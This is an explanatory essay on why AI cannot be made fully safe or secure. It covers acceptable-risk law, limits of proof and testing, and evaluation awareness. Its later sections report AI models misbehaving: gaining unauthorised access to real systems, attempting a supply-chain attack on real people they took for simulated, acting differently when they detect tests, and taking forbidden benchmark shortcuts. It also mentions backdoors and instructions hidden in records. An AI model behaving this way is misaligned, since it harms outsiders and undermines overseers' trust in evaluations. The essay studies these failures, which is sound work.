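# Whether AI Can Be Made Completely Safe and Secure, and How Acceptable Risk Depends on Who Benefits and Who Is Exposed

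## What safety, security and acceptable risk mean

AI safety is roughly the field that deals with accidental harm from artificial intelligence, and AI security the field that deals with harm from attacks. Neither can reduce the risk from a general-purpose system to zero. Complete safety is possible only for narrow claims that someone can specify in full. For instance, an engineer can prove that control software never commands a motor above a set speed, though the proof doesn't cover the motor itself. Nobody can write such a specification for a chatbot that answers millions of people on any subject. The practical question is therefore which of the remaining risks are acceptable, to whom, and who decides.

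Most of the vocabulary of safety and acceptable risk comes from regulators, engineers and courts, who faced these questions about chemicals, food and machinery long before they arose for AI.

### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft the medication instructions that patients take home. The terms apply to it as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
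| Harm | Injury or damage to people, their rights, property or the environment | A patient takes ten times the right dose and dies |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model sometimes writes a wrong dose in fluent, confident prose |
| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be | One fatal overdose in every 50,000 discharges, say |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after protective measures | A pharmacist checks every draft, and a few errors still slip through |
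| Acceptable risk | A risk that a stated decision-maker, by a stated criterion, allows to remain | The hospital board allows the system as long as overdoses are no more common than when doctors wrote the instructions |
| Tolerable risk | In British safety regulation, a risk that people put up with for its benefits, and only while it stays "as low as reasonably practicable" | The hospital must also add a cheap automatic dose check, even if the model already beats the doctors |
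| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not acceptable | The residual risk meets the board's criterion |
| Security | Protection against people who attack or misuse a system on purpose | An intruder cannot raise a dose by hiding an instruction to the model in a patient's record |

Most of these meanings follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which is international guidance for people who draft technical standards. They depart from it in two ways. First, ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, while British regulators use "tolerable" only where whoever is responsible for the risk keeps looking for ways to reduce it. Second, ISO/IEC count only harm to health, property and the environment. This fits AI poorly, since a hiring system can wrong thousands of applicants without injuring any of them. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025),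 Fearnley and Habli trace how AI researchers have extended "safety" beyond its engineering meaning to cover systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms such as damage to mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether this is progress, but it means that two people who both call a model "safe" may have checked for different things.

"Risk" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses. In the standard sense in many disciplines, risk is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, a usage that entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. This product is convenient but loses information. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people and the certainty of killing one person both come to one expected death, but few people would regard the two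 as the same. It therefore helps to distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular exposed person is harmed in a given period, from societal risk, the chance of events that harm many people at once.

### Accidents and attackers

In Guide 51, "safety" covers unacceptable risk whatever its cause, including misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. When people contrast safety with security, they use "safety" more narrowly to mean protection from accidents and malfunctions. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by whether harm is intended, and illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To guard against noise, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the recipient recomputes to see whether anything changed on the way. An enemy who rewrites the message can also compute a new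 checksum, so the sender and recipient need a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

A system can pass a safety test and fail a security test, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that drives well but can be hacked remotely, and a medical AI that keeps its data secure but harms patients through its biases. Safety and security also require different evidence. If the hospital's model writes a wrong dose once in 10,000 ordinary records, that rate is a fair guide to how it will handle next month's ordinary records, but a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker will search for the rare record that causes the error.

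The two goals still depend on each other. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that security is often a precondition for safety. In the case of the hijacked car, for example, the security breach leads to the crash. The goals can also conflict. Engineers who publish a model's inner workings to make faults easier to find may also show attackers its weak points.

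### Why "safe" does not mean "free of risk"

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Safety in this sense therefore leaves some risk. According to ISO/IEC, "safe" is commonly misunderstood to mean protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid the adjective where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". A developer who followed this advice would name the hazard and the protection instead of advertising "safe AI".

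ISO/IEC want the tolerable level of risk reviewed as technology and knowledge improve, so a product can stop being safe without changing. If a cheap dose checker comes on the market next year, the hospital's system may no longer meet a standard that it meets today.

The definition is weakest where it refers to society's values, because societies disagree and some of their members have more say than others. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society argued that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. Nguyen separately gave an example of harm from wrong information in data sets, a chatbot that New York City offered businesses to explain the laws they had to follow. Its wrong answers put at risk the rights of employees and renters, who were not the ones using it.

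Better measurement alone cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable. Even if the hospital knew that its residual risk was exactly one fatal overdose per 200,000 discharges, the board would still need a criterion for deciding whether to go ahead, and every criterion involves a choice. "No worse than the doctors" assumes that the doctors' record is good enough. "Benefits greater than costs" requires a price on a life and a view about whose benefits count. Fearnley and Habli find no universal standard of acceptable risk in safety science, only criteria that vary by industry and application and rest on value judgements. Once the board has chosen a criterion, measurement does constrain its decision. If the criterion is the doctors' record, for example, counting overdoses will show whether the system meets it.

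Value judgments also affect how risk is measured. By the usual standards of science, reporting an effect that doesn't exist is a worse mistake than missing a real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where a false alarm delays a flight but a missed defect may cause a crash. The airline should act on evidence too weak to establish a scientific finding. How much evidence it should require depends on the consequences of each mistake and who would bear them.

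### Zero risk as law: the Delaney clause

American food law contains an attempt to do without this judgement. The general test for a food additive is a reasonable certainty of no harm. When Congress amended the law in 1958, Congressman James Delaney, whose wife had cancer at the time according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, insisted on a stricter rule for cancer. Under that rule, regulators may not approve an additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960. Arthur Flemming, then the health secretary, defended the zero limit by telling Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance, so officials had no basis for exercising discretion. Flemming thought elected representatives should decide whether to relax the rule if the science improved.

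Improved science led to the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals case about two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals. For one of them, Orange No. 17, a scientific panel put a user's lifetime cancer risk at one in 19 billion at most. The judges compared this with eating one peanut containing the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days, which is about 19,000 times more dangerous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the dyes on the ground that such a risk was effectively zero. The court overruled it, "with some reluctance", because Congress had made no exception for trivial risks.

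The court also recognized that the rule could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that doesn't cause cancer but carries a one-in-10-million risk of poisoning. Congress had banned one hazard, which did not eliminate risk overall. A developer could make the same mistake by training a medical chatbot to refuse every question about overdoses, if some of the people it refuses then guess at the answer.

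The clause is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 "as a matter of law", while explaining that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that humans do not share. Food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to reformulate. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* describes a similar case, in which the FDA had to withdraw synthetic flavourings although it considered them safe to eat. A zero-risk rule is workable here because it depends on a yes-or-no finding, whether a substance causes cancer in humans or animals. The rule still involves a value judgement, but Congress made it in advance for every additive and gave the FDA no power to revisit it.

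### "Safe" and "risk-free": the benzene decision

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the opposite answer in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it set limits as low as was feasible for industry. It cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1 without finding that workers exposed to 10 parts per million faced any particular danger.

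The Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit of 1 part per million. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that "safe" is "not the equivalent of 'risk-free'", and that OSHA must find a significant risk before it can call a workplace unsafe. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own logic, since it chose the limit partly to spare employers from removing benzene at levels little higher than those in ordinary outdoor air, and required no medical checks below half the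 limit.

The main disagreement was over the burden of proof. Under OSHA's policy, uncertainty about a chemical's danger favored stricter limits. Stevens's reading required the agency to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, which left workers less protected when the evidence was uncertain, although he let OSHA lean toward overprotection where reputable science supported it. A year later, in its cotton dust decision, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits, a question the earlier case had left open. Anyone who writes rules for AI must also decide whether the developer has to show that a model is acceptable or somebody else has to show that it isn't.

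### What an average can hide

The benzene record also shows how much a risk figure depends on the period it covers. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is one chance in 90,000 per year, which sounds negligible. Over a 45-year working life, the same rate comes to one in 2,000, within a factor of two of the Court's example of a risk worth acting on.

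The choice of group matters even more. OSHA cited a study that found seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 people over 25 years, at exposures higher than those of the late 1970s. That is more than one death per hundred people. If the same seven deaths are averaged over the more than one million American workers exposed to benzene at work, the risk falls below one in 140,000. That figure is also correct, but it doesn't describe the risk the 600 faced.

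This error is easy to make with AI systems because developers often report a single accuracy score. Suppose a model reads scans for a million patients. It misses disease in 20% of the 10,000 patients who have a condition that was rare in its training data, and in 0.1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.3%, so a hospital with a limit of 0.5% would approve the model, and 2,000 of those 10,000 patients would get a false all-clear. A limit on the average cannot protect them, so the hospital needs a limit for each group and has to know which groups to check.

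### Where acceptability enters the process

Engineers apply these ideas through risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, broadly following the general standard ISO 31000. At three points in this process, someone makes a decision about acceptable risk.

**Planning** comes first. The organisation decides what the system is for, who will use it and what level of risk it will accept. The value judgement belongs at this stage. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018; a third edition is in draft) specifies that risk criteria should reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views, whereas Guide 51 refers to the values of society. A company can therefore follow ISO 31000 faithfully, consult the people who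 would be harmed, and still adopt a criterion that suits the company.

**Identification** means listing the hazards. No one decides at this stage whether a risk is acceptable, but any hazard left off the list is accepted by default. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave the example of Cruise, which expanded its driverless cars into San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses. **Analysis** then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It aims to be factual, but analysts have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions, and a cautious assumption can change the estimate a lot.

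**Evaluation** compares the estimate with the criterion. The hospital board can then accept the risk, order more protection, ask for more study or reconsider the whole project. The comparison is often less direct for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly base their criteria on what a model can do rather than on how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also find no settled way to add up risks, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that meets every other criterion.

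**Mitigation** reduces the risks judged unacceptable. ISO/IEC rank design changes first, guards second and warnings last, because guards break and people ignore instructions. The hospital's best option is to have the software copy doses directly from the prescription, so that the model never writes one. The next best is a pharmacist's check, and the last is a line telling patients to consult their doctor. Adding checks helps less than multiplying their failure rates would imply, because several checks can fail from the same cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire can destroy them together. Three AI checkers trained on similar data may likewise miss the same wrong dose.

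After mitigation, the board has to decide again whether to accept the residual risk. By now the hospital has spent money and announced a launch date, and the easiest way to meet the criterion is to loosen it. ISO allows organisations to amend their criteria as circumstances change, and sometimes they should. But a board that raises its limit after seeing the overdose figures has accepted a risk it had earlier refused, and it ought to say so in the record of the decision.

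## How much proof and testing can establish about an AI system

A hospital board that has set a limit on overdoses still needs evidence that its AI system will stay within the limit, and proof and testing can each supply some. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, but only if its assumptions hold. Testing covers only what the testers tried, but it can deal with claims too vague to formalise, such as "the instructions are clear".

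### Why no program can check every other program

Alan Turing found the best-known limit on proof in 1936. He showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If somebody wrote a perfect predictor, somebody else could write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

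Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can decide whether a given program has such a property. Harming people is one example. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is under 100 lines long, because that is a property of its text, which a computer can check by counting the lines.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, worked out the case of harm explicitly:

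1. Take any puzzle-solving program that has no contact with the outside world. It may or may not ever finish.
2. Write a new program: "solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing."
3. The new program does harm if the puzzle-solver finishes, and otherwise does none.
4. Suppose a checker could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones. Its verdict on the new program would reveal whether the puzzle-solver finishes.
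5. The same trick works for every puzzle, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it "opens the safe", which stands for any forbidden act. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below four billion billion, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is short and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture. It passed every time Pérez-Acle tested it, for up to a million steps. Under the same method, a companion program built on the false conjecture that every square number is below one million failed at step 1,001.

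### What a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide whether each may run by reading its code. Companies that use coding agents are in roughly this position. The gatekeeper wants every verdict to rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

A record of a program's run can prove that the program violated a prohibition such as "never open the safe", but it can't prove that the program never will. A program that has run for a thousand steps without opening the safe may still open it on the next. By watching programs run, the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation, but no set of checkable rules can clear all the safe programs without also clearing an unsafe one.

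For some other rules, checkable evidence can confirm neither all the compliant programs nor all the violations. One such rule requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received. Two reports that match so far may diverge later, and if one falls behind, an observer can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow. Another rule requires a program to eventually answer every customer. An answer today is no evidence that tomorrow's customer will get one, and no finite record can show that someone still waiting will wait forever.

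Even a longer rulebook will miss some safe programs. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a program that follows the instruction "if this rulebook certifies me, open the safe; otherwise do nothing". Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook can't certify it. The program therefore does nothing, which makes it safe but uncertified.

If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can test each one by running it for an hour in a sealed-off environment. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If the checker gives its verdict on such a program well before the hour is up, the verdict will be wrong. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that ran programs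 for the full time limit judged the program written against it correctly. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden command, failed every time.

To estimate how often an ordinary program would cause this trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved early. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none. But the test for leaked secrets wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs however long it ran, because some programs publish the same endless report at different speeds.

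Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is some comfort, but AI agents don't write random programs, and an agent that knows about the gatekeeper might write with it in mind. Pérez-Acle says the figures don't estimate how real agents behave.

### Proofs about a chosen program

These theorems still allow us to prove that a particular program is safe. A two-line program that loads the number 7 and returns it will never open the safe, and anyone can verify that at a glance. The theorems rule out a checker that judges every program correctly, but a gatekeeper doesn't need one. It can admit only the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest. The eBPF verifier already does this for small programs that run inside the core of an operating system.

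The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens in toy systems with only a few possible states. The test used the crudest rule, which admits a system only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule would reject fewer safe systems, but some rejections are unavoidable for programs in general.

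It also helps to choose requirements that a visible event can satisfy. For example, "Get a pharmacist's signature before sending anything for this patient" is met once the signature arrives, whereas "Never send a wrong dose" can't be confirmed as met while the hospital's software is still running.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can determine for every AI whether its outputs will always satisfy a given test. They argue that developers should therefore stop trying to verify finished systems of unknown structure and instead build new ones from components with proven properties, combining them only in ways that provably preserve those properties. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way.

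An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always stops. Its inputs also have a maximum size, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are far too many, since even 100-character inputs, at eight bits per character, allow 2^800 possibilities. Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. A second program, the judge, inspects each output, and if it rejects one, the system substitutes a standard reply that the judge is known to accept. The combined system therefore can't emit anything the judge rejects, whatever the network has learned.

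In the hospital, the judge could look up each dose in a table of maximum doses and replace any dose over the maximum with "ask the pharmacist". An engineer could then prove that the software never gives a patient a dose above the table's maximum. This guarantee is probably worth having, but it doesn't establish that the table is correct, or that a dose below the maximum suits a patient with failing kidneys. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

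The guarantee also weakens when a developer runs the network in a loop, as with an AI agent that keeps acting until it finishes a task. Nothing then ensures that the agent stops, and a judge that approves each output separately may miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent to halt after a set number of steps, which makes its behaviour checkable in principle, though not necessarily in practice.

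Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such a check covers only one fixed system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a certified property will survive the next change. Appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of auditing any such system would also need an audit.

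The objection is right, but like the older theorems, it concerns all possible changes. A developer can refuse any update without a new proof, though this will rule out some good updates. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. For a company that wants a system free to rewrite itself, that sacrifice may be all that is in dispute. The hospital has less at stake, but it should still stop relying on a proof about last year's version once the supplier changes the model.

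### Guaranteed safe AI and its model of the world

The most ambitious plan for proofs about AI comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want the most dangerous systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they doubt that testing alone can show this. Their proposal has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
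- **A safety specification** describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to express society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. It shows that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the world model describes.

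In 2024, the labour of writing proofs was itself a large obstacle. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, and a small checking program can confirm every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. That should greatly reduce the labour the verifier requires. But proofs about frontier models may still be far off, because a large network consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, with none of the definitions and intermediate results that mathematicians use to break a theorem into manageable parts.

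Better proof-writing also does little to improve the other two components, the specification and the world model. AI can draft either one, but a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Somebody has to judge whether the premises describe the hospital accurately. To specify "never harm a patient", for example, that person needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues grant that neither is easy to formalise.

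Recent accidents show how a premise of a safety proof can turn out to be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Suppose someone had proved beforehand that nothing Claude did in the simulation could affect an outside computer. Even if the reasoning had been valid, the proof would have protected nobody, because it would have assumed that the tests had no internet access.

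The chance of a disaster is at most the chance of disaster if the world model is right, plus the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a proof puts the first figure at one in a billion per year, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that their model leaves out something important. They can then guarantee only that the chance of disaster is at most about 1%. Tightening the proof to one in a trillion would barely lower that limit, so the engineers should spend their effort on improving the model.

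### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

The philosopher Marcus Arvan doubts that any amount of research could settle how a language model will behave. His Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, which summarises a longer paper, compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything researchers could observe before that date fits both rules equally well. There are endlessly many rules of the second kind, so Arvan concludes that safety testing gives at best an illusion of success. He extends the argument to studies of a model's inner workings, since these also examine only a small sample of situations.

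The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Its logic is sound as far as it goes, but it applies to everything. All the bridges standing today fit the rule "bridges stand only until next Tuesday", and engineers ignore that rule because nothing they know about steel makes Tuesday special. If Arvan's argument made AI tests worthless, it would also make tests of bridges and medicines worthless. It would even undermine Arvan's own remedy, which is to manage AI as societies manage people, through policing and incentives, because knowledge of how people respond to incentives also comes from a finite past.

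Still, Arvan's argument is stronger for AI than for steel, because a model can take in information about the date and its surroundings, including signs that someone is testing it, and its behaviour can depend on that information. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect. A language model could therefore behave well only until circumstances change. Judging how likely this is requires evidence about real models, which logic alone can't supply.

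Arvan's conclusion also goes too far where proofs are available. The hospital's dose filter works on every future date, because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. But the argument does show that we can't infer good behaviour elsewhere from good behaviour in tests without assuming something about how the two situations resemble each other, and every calculation from test results needs such an assumption.

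### What a clean test run shows

The basic calculation assumes that test cases resemble real use, that the results are independent of each other, and that testers notice every failure. Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on one request. The chance that it passes *n* requests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. How large could *p* be before a perfect score became surprising? By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5%, so:

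(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, the chance of passing every test would have been less than one in 20.

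| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 333 million | 3 |

An AI system that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion requests daily. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. Whether 3,000 failures a day would be acceptable depends on what the failures are, since wrong medical doses would do far more harm than clumsy sentences.

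The rule limits smaller organisations more because they have fewer cases. To show from experience that fatal overdoses occur less than once in 200,000 discharges, the hospital board needs 600,000 discharges without one, which would take 30 years at a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year. The hospital could get results faster by testing the model on old records, but it would then be counting the model's wrong doses and estimating how many of them would have killed someone.

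The rule also applies separately to each group of people. If 1% of a million test patients have a rare condition, only 10,000 tests cover that group, and its highest plausible failure rate is 100 times that for all patients.

A single failure in the million tests would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Developers would normally then fix the fault, but strictly speaking the fixed system is a new one, and its count of clean tests starts from zero.

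### Why testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability

Engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours in an airliner's most critical systems. The rule of three applies to hours as well as requests, so demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion flying hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, shows how long a program must be tested to support a claim about its reliability. If someone begins with no view about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion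 would first need to see the program run for about a billion hours without failing.

Someone who starts with good reasons to trust the software can reach the target sooner, but their confidence then depends mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible reasons, including a careful development process and several independently written versions of the software. They concluded that the available evidence could not justify confidence at such extreme levels.

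AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because software is easy to copy. A million copies running side by side would complete three billion hours in about four months. But they would have to run in a simulator, and the result would be only as good as the simulator's mix of ordinary and dangerous situations. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with their world model, and more testing doesn't remove it. Giving the AI a less critical job is usually easier. If a pharmacist or a simple dose filter reliably stops the worst errors, the hospital no longer needs a one-in-a-billion failure rate from the model.

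### Where the calculation breaks down

Test results may stop applying when conditions of use change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This record supports a low failure rate only while the surroundings stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Similarly, the hospital's pharmacists might start skimming the drafts after a year of good ones. Harm would then become more frequent even though the model was the same, because the earlier rate depended on careful checking. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create new situations, and advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

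Tests may also be less independent than they look. Suppose a developer gets its million test prompts by rewording each of 1,000 scenarios 1,000 times. If the model handles all the rewordings of a scenario in the same way, the developer has in effect run only 1,000 tests. The plausible failure rate is then 0.3%, or 3 million failures a day instead of 3,000. Real test sets fall somewhere in between, so the number of prompts means little unless we also know how different they are.

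Failures in use can be dependent too, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. An average of 3,000 failures a day could mean one every half minute. It could also mean few failures all year except on one day, when a million requests go wrong, perhaps because a new drug name confuses the model in every hospital at once. The two patterns pose the same average risk to an individual but very different societal risks, and the rule of three doesn't distinguish them.

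Testers also overlook failures. If they notice only half, the plausible rate doubles to 6/*n*. Failures are easy to overlook when another AI system does the searching, which is necessary when there are too many records for people to read. Anthropic's first search for its cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but had been left out of the search. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

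The calculation doesn't apply at all to deliberate attackers, whose inputs are not a random sample.

### Models that recognise tests

Recent AI models may behave more carefully when they can tell they are being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to detect testing "evaluation awareness." In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how a model could exploit it by underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities or by appearing more cooperative than it is.

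The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

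In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of a million test runs, only the other 40,000 would be evidence about its behaviour when it suspects nothing. The rule of three would then give a plausible failure rate in that state of 3 in 40,000, or 75,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. This is the most that this one problem could weaken the result, not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves. A model can wonder about a test without concluding that it is in one, or reach that conclusion without acting differently.

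The important question is therefore whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used readings of the model's internal states. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

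In one small experiment, a model took forbidden shortcuts much less often when told it was in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take such shortcuts, and it took them in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

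*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted its results strongly, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

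The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added announced a test, but its mention of "agent behaviour" also hinted at the purpose, and models may respond mainly to what they think a test is about. This is only a guess, since the models also differ. Either way, the bias has no fixed direction, so a developer can't add a safety margin to its test results and assume that the truth lies within it. Hsu and Arnesen propose measuring the gap between tests and real use directly and continuing to track it. This seems the right response, although some of the evidence would then come only after release.

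Developers can also combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limitations. The methods may also miss the same problems, because a model that detects a fixed test may also detect an audit.

Models can make the opposite mistake and treat real life as a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that its victims rely on, against real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its reasoning, the model often treated the targets as simulated, on grounds that did not hold up. It also frequently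 attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer that dismisses such a failure as play-acting assumes the model can reliably tell a simulation from the real world, which Mythos 5 could not do in July 2026.

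## Whether an AI system can be made fully secure

Nobody knows how to fully secure an AI system that must read text from strangers and act on it. Parts of such a system can have firm guarantees, and one method of encryption is mathematically unbreakable. The rest of security depends on assumptions about what attackers know and what resources they have, and these assumptions go out of date.

### Why past failure rates don't predict attacks

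An attacker who finds the rare kind of record that makes the hospital's model write a wrong dose can use it every day. If one record in a million has this effect, the failure rate for the patients the attacker chooses rises from one in a million to nearly 100%, even though the model has not changed.

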